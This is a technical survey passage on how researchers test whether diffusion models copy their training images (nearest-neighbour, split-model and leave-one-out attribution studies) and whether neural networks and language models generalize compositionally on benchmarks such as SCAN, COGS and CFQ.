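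Somepalli and colleagues used these methods to find outright copies in the output of diffusion models trained on 300 or 3,000 celebrity portraits. A model trained on the full collection produced faces that were very similar, but not identical, to the nearest training face. The team detected no copying in a model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, but found clear copies from Stable Diffusion, which had trained on far more images. They searched only 12 million of its roughly 2 billion training images, so they probably missed other copies.

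Nasr and colleagues searched for copies from Stable Diffusion more systematically. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, starting from different random noise. Different noise normally leads to different pictures, so they suspected a memorized image if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, among the 175 million pictures, they found copies of 94 training images to within a pixel distance of 0.15, or 109 when they judged by eye. They had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies, so the rate in ordinary use could be even lower.

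Removing duplicates from the training data did not completely stop diffusion models from copying training images. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, still extracted near-copies from newer systems, including some whose developers had removed duplicates. Some outputs kept most of a training image and changed the rest, and Webster had to mask the parts that varied to detect these copies.

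### Sparse and dense regions

One model can produce both copies and new images, so asking whether the model as a whole memorizes may not make much sense. Merger and Goldt argue that memorization depends on where in the data an image lies. Photographs of planes against a blue sky, for example, are fairly close to one another in pixel distance, so they form a dense region. A photograph with few others near it lies in a sparse region.

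Their theory treats a diffusion model as placing a small hill of probability on each training image. An ideal model would shrink these hills to points and produce only copies of the training images. If the hills have some width, they overlap wherever training images are close together, and the model can generate images that lie between them. An isolated image's hill doesn't overlap with any others, so anything the model generates there will be close to that image.

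Merger and Goldt define the local coverage of a point *x* as the probability *p*(*x*) that a randomly drawn image falls within a fixed distance of it. With *P* training images, the expected number within that distance is *P* × *p*(*x*), and the chance that there are none is (1 − *p*(*x*))^*P*. For example, with 1,000 training images, a point in a dense region where *p* is 1/100 has ten expected neighbours and about a 0.004% chance of having none. A point in a sparse region where *p* is 1/100,000 has 0.01 expected neighbours and a 99% chance of having none.

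The theorem concerns images with a very large number of pixel values, *N*. Merger and Goldt write the number of training images as *e*^(α*N*) and the local coverage as approximately *e*^(ν*N*), where ν is negative and varies from region to region. The expected number of neighbours is then about *e*^((α+ν)*N*). As *N* grows, this number goes to zero where ν < −α, so the model should memorize there, and to infinity where ν > −α, so the model should generalize there. More training data means a larger α, so the model should begin to generalize in dense regions first and in sparse regions last.

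They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs, by training models on subsets of different sizes, starting at 1,000 images. They measured the sparsity around each training image as its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. Then they generated 4,000 images from each model, assigned each one to its nearest training image and computed the ratio *d*₁/*d*₂. Training images in sparse regions had a larger share of copies. At the usual threshold of 1/3, a single model copied some training images and produced new images elsewhere. With more training data, copying became rarer and depended less on sparsity.

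The geometry of the data can't explain the result by itself. Merger and Goldt replaced the generated images with real photographs from outside the training set, and the ratio hardly changed with sparsity. The check was needed because the second-nearest image is far away in a sparse region, which could make the ratio small whatever the model does.

The same pattern held for whole classes. Images of planes and ships, which often have similar blue backgrounds, were memorized less than images of trucks and cars. In a collection of celebrity portraits, about 5% showed someone wearing a hat. These portraits were more varied than the rest, and the model memorized them more.

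The evidence supports the general claim better than it supports the exact criterion. The theory predicts a sharp threshold, while the experiments showed a gradual increase, and Merger and Goldt didn't measure where the threshold should fall. Their theory also measures the distance between images using raw pixels. A trained model may represent images differently, so two pictures that are far apart in pixel space could be close together in the model's representation.

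### Training without the example

Nearest-neighbour checks measure resemblance, but a generated image can resemble a training picture that had no effect on it. Two tourists can take almost the same photograph of the Eiffel Tower without either having seen the other's. A counterfactual test checks for such an effect by examining what the model would have generated if the picture had not been in its training data.

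Vitaly Feldman gave a standard definition for classifiers, which assign labels to their inputs, in 2020. The memorization score of a training example is:

score = (probability that a model trained with the example labels it correctly) − (probability that a model trained without it labels it correctly)

The probabilities are over the randomness in training, so estimating them requires training many models. Suppose a photograph shows a cat in such an odd position that 95% of models trained on it label it correctly, but only 10% of models trained without it do. Its score is 0.85. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the two figures might be 98% and 97%, giving a score of 0.01. Feldman argued that a classifier may need to memorize in this sense to be accurate, because some kinds of images are so rare that the training data includes only one or two examples. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the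 same could be true of image generators.

For language models, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues measured the share of a passage's tokens that a model predicts correctly, instead of whether it predicts the correct label. The score is the average share for models trained on the passage minus the average for models trained without it. If the averages are 90% and 35%, the score is 0.55. Predictable text, such as a counting sequence, would score close to zero because any competent model can continue it.

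Both definitions measure how a training example affects a model's performance on that same example. To trace a generated image to its sources, one has to measure how removing a training example would affect the generated image instead. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) gives a direct measure, the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference between the generated image's scores under the original model and under a model retrained without the example. With 50,000 training images, measuring this for every image would require training 50,000 more models. Most researchers therefore use approximations, which estimate how the model's parameters would have shifted if the example had counted for slightly less.

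### Two models with no shared examples

A version with only two models takes much less compute. The tester splits the training data in half, trains a model on each half, and has both generate an image from the same random noise. A model can only copy from its own half, so if the models are copying, the two images should differ. If the images are nearly the same, neither can depend on a picture that appeared in only one half.

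Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, ran this test on faces and bedrooms. They first removed images with a close match, since near-duplicates split between the two halves could have led both models to the same output. With enough data, the two models converged to virtually the same function. The amount needed depended on the network's design, the image size and the kind of image. Even with 100,000 faces in each half, the two models sometimes produced different faces from the same starting noise, and in those cases their outputs diverged about midway through denoising.

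This is good evidence against copying, and it doesn't depend on measuring distance to the training set. But both halves come from the same collection and contain the same common kinds of picture, so the two models could agree because each had learned to reproduce those.

### Removing each image in turn

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, carried out leave-one-out tests without retraining by using a diffusion ensemble, a group of diffusion models that are each trained separately on a different part of the data. At every step of generation, each component predicts the image without noise, and the ensemble uses the average of these predictions. To remove a training image, they switch off every component that was trained on it.

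This works only if every other image still has at least one component that trained on it after those components are switched off. Dai and Gifford give each image a code of ones and zeros, with a one for every component that trains on it. All codes are different but contain the same number of ones. With four components and two ones per code, there are six possible codes: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. To remove the image with code 1100, they would switch off the first two components. Every other code has a one in the third or fourth position, so each of the other images still has at least one active component that trained on it.

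The number of codes grows very quickly with the number of components. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), mostly used 22 components, each trained on about half the data. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 components out of 22, so 22 training runs can replace hundreds of thousands.

For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed each unit of training data in turn and generated the image again from the same noise. They call the largest resulting change the counterfactual radius. If removing each of three units changed the image by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.31, the radius would be 0.31, and the third unit would be a plausible source. If the radius is close to zero, removing any single unit would have left the image practically the same.

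They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothing, objects, faces and art. In 16 ensembles a unit was a single image, in six it was all images of one person, and in two it was all works by one artist. In all three groups, the radius was smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest.

Across the ensembles, the average radius fell with the size of the training set roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in data shrank the radius by a roughly constant factor. The fit was fairly close for change measured in pixels (*R*² = 0.85) and looser for change measured in features meant to capture an image's content (*R*² = 0.59). Some of the scatter probably comes from pooling very different collections. In the 2024 version, with 23 ensembles, the trend was not statistically significant for two of the five distance measures.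 The 2026 paper reports that the trend persists with all four of its measures.

Dai and Gifford also tested several other explanations. Removing one image might matter less in a larger dataset simply because the image is a smaller share of it. To keep that share constant, they divided the MNIST collection of handwritten digits into 96 units and always removed one unit, about three images out of 256 or 85 out of 8,192. The radius still fell as the dataset grew. It also fell when they trained on every image the same number of times, and in models that responded to text prompts or class labels.

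Averaging many components might make an ensemble's output less sensitive to any one image than a single network's output would be. For their most important check, Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch: one on 256 digits, one on 1,024 digits, and one for each possible removal of a single digit from either set. The radius was again smaller with more data. This confirms the direction of the effect, but only for small pictures of digits and at most 1,024 of them. The results for larger datasets still rest on ensembles. In their favour, the outputs barely changed even though removing a unit typically switches off about half the components, which one would expect to disturb the output more than removing one image from an ordinary model.

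### The nearest image is often not a cause

Dai and Gifford then used their ensembles to test the nearest-neighbour check. They attributed each generated image to the training image it most resembled, removed that training image and the rest of its unit, and generated the image again. If the new image was still closest to the removed training image, the resemblance did not depend on it, and the attribution was wrong.

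Attributions can also change by accident, because removing anything disturbs the output a little. The false attribution rate corrects for this. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the attribution stays the same after they remove the attributed unit, and *p*₂ the probability that it stays the same after they remove a random other unit. A wrong attribution survives the removal of its unit only if no accidental change occurs. If accidental changes are independent of whether the attribution was right, then *p*₁ is the false attribution rate times *p*₂, so:

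false attribution rate = *p*₁ / *p*₂

For example, if 60% of attributions survive the removal of the attributed unit and 80% survive the removal of a random one, the rate is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

The rate rose almost without interruption as the training sets grew in two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on pictures of clothing. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, an article on a trade blog about images, describes the rate as approaching 1 for large training sets.

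An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated an image whose nearest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's work from the training data clearly changed the image. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated an image whose nearest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged.

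Even with little training data, an image's resemblance to an output can be a poor guide to its influence on that output. In the 2024 study, Dai and Gifford used an ensemble trained on 384 images. For each of 1,024 outputs, they compared the eight training images most similar to it with the eight whose removal changed it most. The two groups shared at least one image for 272 outputs, compared with about 159 expected by chance. With ordinary models retrained from scratch, the figure was 283. Similar images were therefore more likely than others to be influential, but for most outputs, none of the eight most similar images was among the eight most influential.

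Part of that mismatch may be noise. Full removal and retraining both disturb a model in ways that have little to do with the missing image, which could change the order of images with small effects. When Dai and Gifford instead estimated the effect of removal from the ensemble's response to very small changes in each component's weight, the two groups overlapped for 838 outputs. Noise is a less likely explanation for the Jones painting, where removal had hardly any effect.

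### Redundant sources

A generated picture that doesn't depend on any single training image can still be a copy. Suppose a training set contains two identical files of a painting, and the model reproduces the painting. If either file is removed, the model can still copy the other, so neither counts as responsible in a leave-one-out test. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been enough on its own.

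Dai and Gifford conjecture that a broader kind of redundancy explains their results. The features a model relies on may be spread across many training images, so that losing a few makes little difference. If so, removing duplicates could make outputs easier to trace, even though it generally reduces copying. The conjecture would also apply to other kinds of model, since the redundancy is in the data, but MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) notes that it is not yet settled whether language models behave the same way. The deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues hints that they do, since a language model could still produce many deleted passages because near-duplicates remained in its training data.

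Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its developers removed all of Hockney's work from the training data. Dai called the case speculative but said that it could, if traces of the painting remained elsewhere in the data. Parodies of the painting, or photographs with it in the background, might be enough. The model would then still have learned the painting from its training data, though not from the original file. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributable outputs might help a company argue that it never had access to a copyrighted work. That argument seems weak when an output is unattributable because the data contains other copies of the same work.

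Removing larger groups of training data has larger effects, and at the extreme, every output depends on the training set as a whole. In an experiment reported in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers removed the 1,000 training images found to have the most influence on a generated picture, then retrained. Starting from the same noise, the new models produced visibly distorted versions of the picture. *GUDA* (2026) defines a group's influence by comparing a model trained on everything with one trained without the group. Neither paper contradicts Dai and Gifford, who studied one unit at a time and say that their findings don't rule out attribution to larger sets.

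Dai and Gifford report averages, which allow for exceptions, and they acknowledge that commercial models trained on about a billion images still produce near-copies at a rate of around one in a million. This is expected if copying depends on local coverage, since even an enormous dataset can have sparse regions, and heavy duplication can cause copying elsewhere. Their largest training set was about 6,000 times smaller than a billion images, so applying the power law to commercial systems is a long extrapolation. Strictly unattributable outputs were also rare. In an ensemble that generated digits in pure black and white, where two images can match exactly, only 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed identical whichever unit they removed.

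### Independence is not composition

In MIT's account of the work, Gifford calls the models creative and says they produce "brand new outputs" rather than copying what they take in. The experiments support the narrower claim that many outputs don't depend on any one image, person or artist, but they don't show how the models produce those outputs.

Suppose the small generator from the blue-ring example had trained on 5,000 drawings of blue rings. Removing any one of them would not visibly change the blue ring it draws. Two models trained on separate halves would probably draw much the same ring, and *d*₁/*d*₂ would be close to 1 because so many training drawings would be similar to the result. The generator would pass all three tests for copying, but it might have learned "blue ring" as a single pattern, without separating the colour from the shape. It might also be blending whole drawings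 that were already alike.

Testing whether the model can combine the two would require removing all 5,000 drawings at once while keeping the blue crosses and red rings. Nobody can do that reliably with a billion web images, so researchers who want to test composition usually build their own training data.

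## Benchmarks of new combinations

To build a benchmark for compositional generalization, researchers choose a set of parts and rules for joining them, then generate many combinations. They train a model on some of these and test it on others, but every part and rule in the test also occurs in training. A model that has learned the parts and rules can pass, while a model that only stores whole examples should fail. How well the benchmark separates the two depends on which combinations the researchers hold out.

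### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. The commands use 13 words, and the outputs use six actions. "Jump" means JUMP, "jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP. "After" reverses the order, so "jump after walk twice" means WALK WALK JUMP.

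Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard design for machine translation, from scratch on these commands. When a random 80% of the commands were used for training, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. With only 2%, it got about 54% right. But even in the 2% experiment, the test commands were close to the training data. Every command without "and" or "after", including those that formed half of a longer command, also occurred in training, on average eight times, so the network only had to join two familiar halves.

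The "jump" split is much harder. The training data includes "jump" by itself, and the simple and composed commands for every other action, such as "walk", "walk twice" and "run around left". The test uses the composed commands that contain "jump". Someone who knows that "walk" means WALK, "walk twice" means WALK WALK and "jump" means JUMP can work out "jump twice". The best network on this split got 1.2% of the test right. The network that did best overall got 0.08%, and in a typical run it solved just two commands, both beginning with "jump and".

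The network's internal representations suggest why. Lake and Baroni compared the representations of different commands, using a measure that is 1 for those pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, followed by "walk", at 0.65. The closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other actions, so what it had learned about "walk twice" and "run twice" did not carry over to "jump".

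When Lake and Baroni gave "turn left" the same treatment, the best network got 90.3% right. This case differs because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", so the network saw it in many contexts. Still, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which suggests it hadn't learned a rule for "and".

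The "jump" split may be too harsh. Like the red and green digits that no network could recolour, it gives the learner almost no evidence that the new item behaves like the old ones. Lake and Baroni concede this, and they retrained the network with a few composed "jump" commands added to the training data. It got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right after training with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. A pure lookup table would not have improved this much on other commands, though 32 examples is more than a learner with a general rule would have needed. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization.

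In a separate test of length, the training commands required up to 22 actions and the test commands required 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% of the test commands right. When the researchers forced it to produce an answer of the correct length, the figure rose to 60.2%, so much of the failure came from stopping at the wrong point.

### COGS

SCAN covers very little of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests whether a model can translate ordinary English sentences into logical formulas that represent who did what to whom. The training data has deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The benchmark has 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 test sentences for each.

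Kim and Linzen trained small networks from scratch, including Transformers, the design behind most current language models. All scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences of the same kinds as in training. On combinations left out of training, Transformers averaged 35%, and the two kinds of recurrent network averaged 32% and 16%.

These averages combine two different results. In the lexical cases, the model has to put a familiar word into a familiar structure, as with the hedgehog. The networks got some of these right, and Transformers got nearly all the cases that turned an active verb into a passive one. In the structural cases, the structure is new. The training data includes "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "on the plate" describes the object, but no sentence in which such a phrase describes the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". Other structural cases nest clauses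 more deeply than any training sentence. Accuracy on all the structural cases was at or near zero. Giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one improved accuracy considerably, but only in the lexical cases.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the lexical cases amount to filling in fixed templates. A model could store "A ___ ate the ___" with its formula and put "hedgehog" in one of the blanks. A high score on these cases is therefore evidence only that the model can recombine words, since it could still be looking up the sentence structures.

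An answer also counts as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the notation that strongly affect the scores, and argues that the benchmark therefore partly measures skill with the notation, not with meaning. Kim and Linzen had checked for one such problem, the numbering of the variables. Among the errors on deeply nested sentences, only 0.5% had the right structure and the wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the network ended its answer too early. That rules out numbering as the main cause of those errors, but not other details of the format.

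### CFQ and compound divergence

The held-out combinations in SCAN and COGS were chosen by hand. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much any split into training and test sets tests composition. It calls the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In a good split, each atom should be about as common in the test set as in the training set, so that a failure can't be due to unfamiliar parts, while the compounds should differ as much as possible between the two sets.

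Suppose the training set consists of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set consists of "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Each verb, name and question form is equally common in both sets. But the training set pairs "who" with directing and "did" with producing, and the test set does the opposite.

To put a number on this, let *p*ₖ be the share of item *k* in the training set and *q*ₖ its share in the test set. The similarity of the two sets is the sum over all items of

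*p*ₖ^α × *q*ₖ^(1 − α)

and the divergence is 1 minus that sum. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no item in common. Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5 for atoms, which treats training and test alike. For compounds they use α = 0.1, because what matters most there is whether a compound occurs in training at all.

The effect of α is easiest to see with only two compounds, "who directed" and "who produced". Suppose the test set is 10% "who directed" and 90% "who produced". If the training set has the reverse proportions, the similarity at α = 0.1 is 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9, or about 0.85, so the divergence is about 0.15. The table shows the divergence as "who produced" becomes rarer in training.

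| Share of "who produced" in training | Divergence with α = 0.1 | Divergence with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.68 |

With α = 0.1, the divergence stays fairly low as long as the training set contains a few examples, but jumps when it contains none. This jump doesn't occur with α = 0.5.

Keysers and colleagues applied this to CFQ, a set of 239,357 computer-generated questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, which a model has to translate into database queries. They generated each question from explicit rules, so they knew exactly which atoms and compounds it contained. Their hardest splits have an atom divergence of 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. A split in which no query pattern from the test occurs in training seems demanding, but has a compound divergence of only 0.008 because nearly all the smaller combinations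 in the test also occur in training.

The three kinds of network tested failed to generalize compositionally, and their accuracy closely tracked compound divergence, falling as it rose. Kim and Linzen object that a split chosen by statistics may not correspond to any principled difference in language. They prefer combinations that never occur in training and that a linguist can describe.

### Several abilities under one name

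A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, which makes a single score for "compositionality" hard to interpret. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, separate five abilities:

- Systematicity is recombining known parts and rules, as in SCAN's "jump" split.
- Productivity is handling longer or deeper combinations than those in training, as in SCAN's length split.
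- Substitutivity is giving the same answer when a synonym replaces a word.
- Localism is working out each part from its own pieces, without interference from the rest of the expression.
- Overgeneralization is applying a rule even where the training data contains an exception to it.

Applying a rule where it doesn't hold is an error, but it can be good evidence that the learner has the rule. A child who says "goed" probably didn't copy it from an adult. COGS can't detect this kind of error because Kim and Linzen left out cases where a rule should not apply. English speakers say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", and a model that accepted both would not score any lower.

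Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 that a network might learn to extract rules if it trained on many small environments governed by similar ones. They used this method, which they called meta-learning for compositionality, to train their 2023 network, which Goodale and Mascarenhas later examined. Each training episode gave the invented words new meanings, so remembering earlier meanings did not help. The network performed about as well as people on new episodes and almost solved the "jump" split, but it still failed SCAN's length split and the structural cases in COGS.

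Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network's answers sometimes changed depending on which words were assigned to which meanings. Another objection is that the episodes gave the network a lot of practice at exactly the kind of composition the test required. The result is good evidence that an ordinary network can learn to compose within a familiar family of tasks, but the failures on length and structure suggest that the skill didn't extend far outside that family.

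### Rewarding composed answers

Recent work on language models has focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, and func_15 puts each character in angle quotation marks. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

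The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, all 25 functions one at a time. They then hid the definitions and trained the model to combine some of the functions, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. The test problems combined the other functions, which the model had practised only on their own. This is essentially SCAN's "jump" split with a pretrained model.

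| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The last model also got about 15% of four-function problems right, although its training problems never combined more than two. Before this training, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored the composition, for instance by applying only one function. Afterwards none did, and the main remaining error was getting an individual function wrong. There is still a gap to explain, because a model that got each function right 90% of the time, independently, would solve 73% of three-function problems. Perhaps functions are harder to apply to the longer and odder strings that other functions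 produce.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of Countdown, and it then solved about 17% of the three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on composed string problems raised this to 35%, with no further Countdown training. A model that had learned to compose strings but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

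Other studies also indicate that training on individual skills isn't enough to teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%.

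Researchers disagree about whether a model can begin to compose from rewards alone. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on composed problems did not help unless the model had first seen worked two-part examples. The paper notes that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested models on four-function string problems. With reinforcement learning alone, the model stayed below 3%. A model first trained on composed examples reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50%.

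A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct attempts that the model makes. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is 0.8%, so there is almost nothing to reward. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-function problems, which their model could already solve sometimes.

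More functions also mean a longer answer, so these results could show only that the models learned to write longer answers. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tried to separate composition from length by sorting Countdown solutions by structure as well as size. The expression (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) splits evenly into two halves, while in 8 − (2 × (3 + 1)) each step is the right-hand part of the next. After reinforcement learning, models could produce structures that had not appeared in training, which is evidence that they had learned more than how to write longer answers. But they remained weak on right-nested expressions, even compared with other expressions of the same depth.

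### New skill or better ranking?

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. One way to check is to allow many attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If they are right, the original model should catch up with the trained one as the number of attempts grows. Yuan and colleagues found that it did for problems with one or two functions. For five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, which suggests that it had learned something new.

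*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) reports a different result on the older benchmarks. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate the correct answers, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the models' scores when trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward.

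| Test | Llama, imitation only | Llama, with rewards | Qwen, imitation only | Qwen, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, average of the hardest splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Rewards helped everywhere, but mostly by a few points. A second reward, which gave partial credit for correct parts and correct structure, raised Llama to 23.4% on the longer SCAN sequences. But with ten attempts per command, the imitation-only version reached 23.8% and the partial-credit version reached 24.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from ranking correct answers higher.

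Yuan and colleagues argue that such results arise when the original model can already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts. That fits CFQ, where ten attempts brought the imitation-only model to 83%. It fits the SCAN length test less well, because about three-quarters of the commands remained unsolved, though ten attempts are far fewer than 1,024. The training problems may matter more. Fu and Liu's models were rewarded on problems whose answers they had already learned to imitate, so there may have been little pressure to find a more general method.

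The SCAN scores are also surprisingly low compared with those from 2017, when the best small recurrent network got 20.8% on length and 90.3% on "turn left". The comparison slightly favors the old networks, since Lake and Baroni reported the best of 180 designs for each test. Still, pretraining on a vast amount of text evidently didn't make these problems easy.

Fu and Liu also examined the models' wrong answers. They took the three-token sequences in each one, removed any that also appeared in the correct answer, and checked how common the rest were in the training answers. On CFQ and GeoQuery, a set of geography questions, the remaining sequences were more common for models trained by imitation than for models trained with rewards. This looks like partial lookup, where a model that can't build the right answer produces fragments that are frequent in its training data.

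### Composing from examples in the prompt

Models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without further training. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 open models could combine two skills learned this way. In one task, a star before a pair of words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after the pair means "swap them". The prompt contains examples of each operation alone and a few of both together. Given "Rich Humble" with both symbols, the model should answer "Proud Poor".

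Extra examples of the individual operations usually made the models worse at combining them. When the number of examples for each operation rose from 2 to 30, the accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter model fell by 7.5% on average. More examples of the combined task helped. The models' errors suggest that they often matched the question to whichever examples it resembled and performed only the operation those examples showed, so adding examples of opposites made them more likely to give opposites without swapping.

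In another test, the researchers replaced the symbols in the combined examples and the question but kept the words. The number of single-operation examples then had little effect, which suggests the models had been matching mainly by symbol, a form of lookup. Many of the 12 models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

### Composition outside the network

A system can also combine skills through the software around a language model, known as a harness. An ordinary harness adds each step of the work to one growing prompt, which eventually becomes unlike anything the model trained on. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative called a Recursive Language Model. This harness keeps the long text outside the prompt and lets the model write a program that splits the text into pieces and sends each piece to a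 fresh copy of a language model. Each copy receives a short, familiar kind of request, even if the whole task is new.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one of the six settings, the training texts had at most 64,000 tokens and the test texts had 2 to 4 million. With the recursive harness, scores on the long tasks rose closely in line with scores on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. The harness also helped skills transfer between subjects. After learning to find documents with a similar writing style, for instance, the system got better at finding similar mathematics problems.

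On a harder set of eight benchmarks, a model trained on simplified, artificial versions of the steps it would face inside the harness scored 26.9% higher on average than the original model in the same harness. It also used about half as many tokens.

Whether this counts as compositional generalization depends on whether we assess the whole system or the network within it. The system solves tasks unlike those in its training, but Zhang and colleagues found that the main model's steps on long tasks were often very similar to its steps in training. The program supplies the rule for combining the pieces, so the network mostly has to recognize a familiar situation and handle a familiar piece. This approach fails when the strategy depends on the length of the text. A system with another harness learned to read fixed portions of the data, which worked on short texts but failed on long ones.

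Most of the experiments with trained language models used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so these percentages are better evidence of how training affects composition than of what the best language models can do.

### Was the combination really new?

The networks in SCAN's first test had trained only on SCAN commands, so they could not have seen the test combinations elsewhere. A language model has usually trained on much of the web. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls the resulting problem combination leakage, where a combination that researchers leave out of their own examples may still have appeared in the pretraining data. SCAN itself has been on a public website for years, along with its answers. Nobody can reliably search trillions of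 tokens for every paraphrase of a combination.

Leakage of test answers into pretraining data mainly casts doubt on a model's successes. A model that fails SCAN's length test evidently has not memorized the answers in a usable form, even if they were in its pretraining data.

The most common remedy for leakage is an invented language. The names in the string experiments mean nothing, so a model can't have read what func_16 does. But the underlying combination isn't new, because a web-trained model has seen a lot of code that removes repeats and then adds punctuation. This is less of a threat to the main result of Yuan and colleagues, because all their models started from the same pretrained model. Leakage could raise every score, but it can't easily explain why one kind of further training reached 64% and another 15%.

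In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pretraining. They trained a Transformer from scratch on chains of invented symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what it had seen. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to solve held-out problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with many more attempts. This is stronger evidence that rewards can produce new combinations, but the task is much simpler than natural language. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work, since real skills rarely come in separate, labelled pieces.

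Testing a model on material written after its training data ends keeps the task realistic, but a recent date is only a rough guide to novelty. When Cooper and colleagues collected recent Wikipedia articles as controls, a few contained older text. The problem is worse for combinations, because a new exam question can join two ideas in the same way as thousands of old ones.

Xu and colleagues avoid the issue by holding nothing out. They show a model every example in a small dataset and ask for a program that generates the dataset. Each of the 16 examples has a string of four letters as input and a grid of 16 cells as output. Each letter has two possible values and controls four of the cells.

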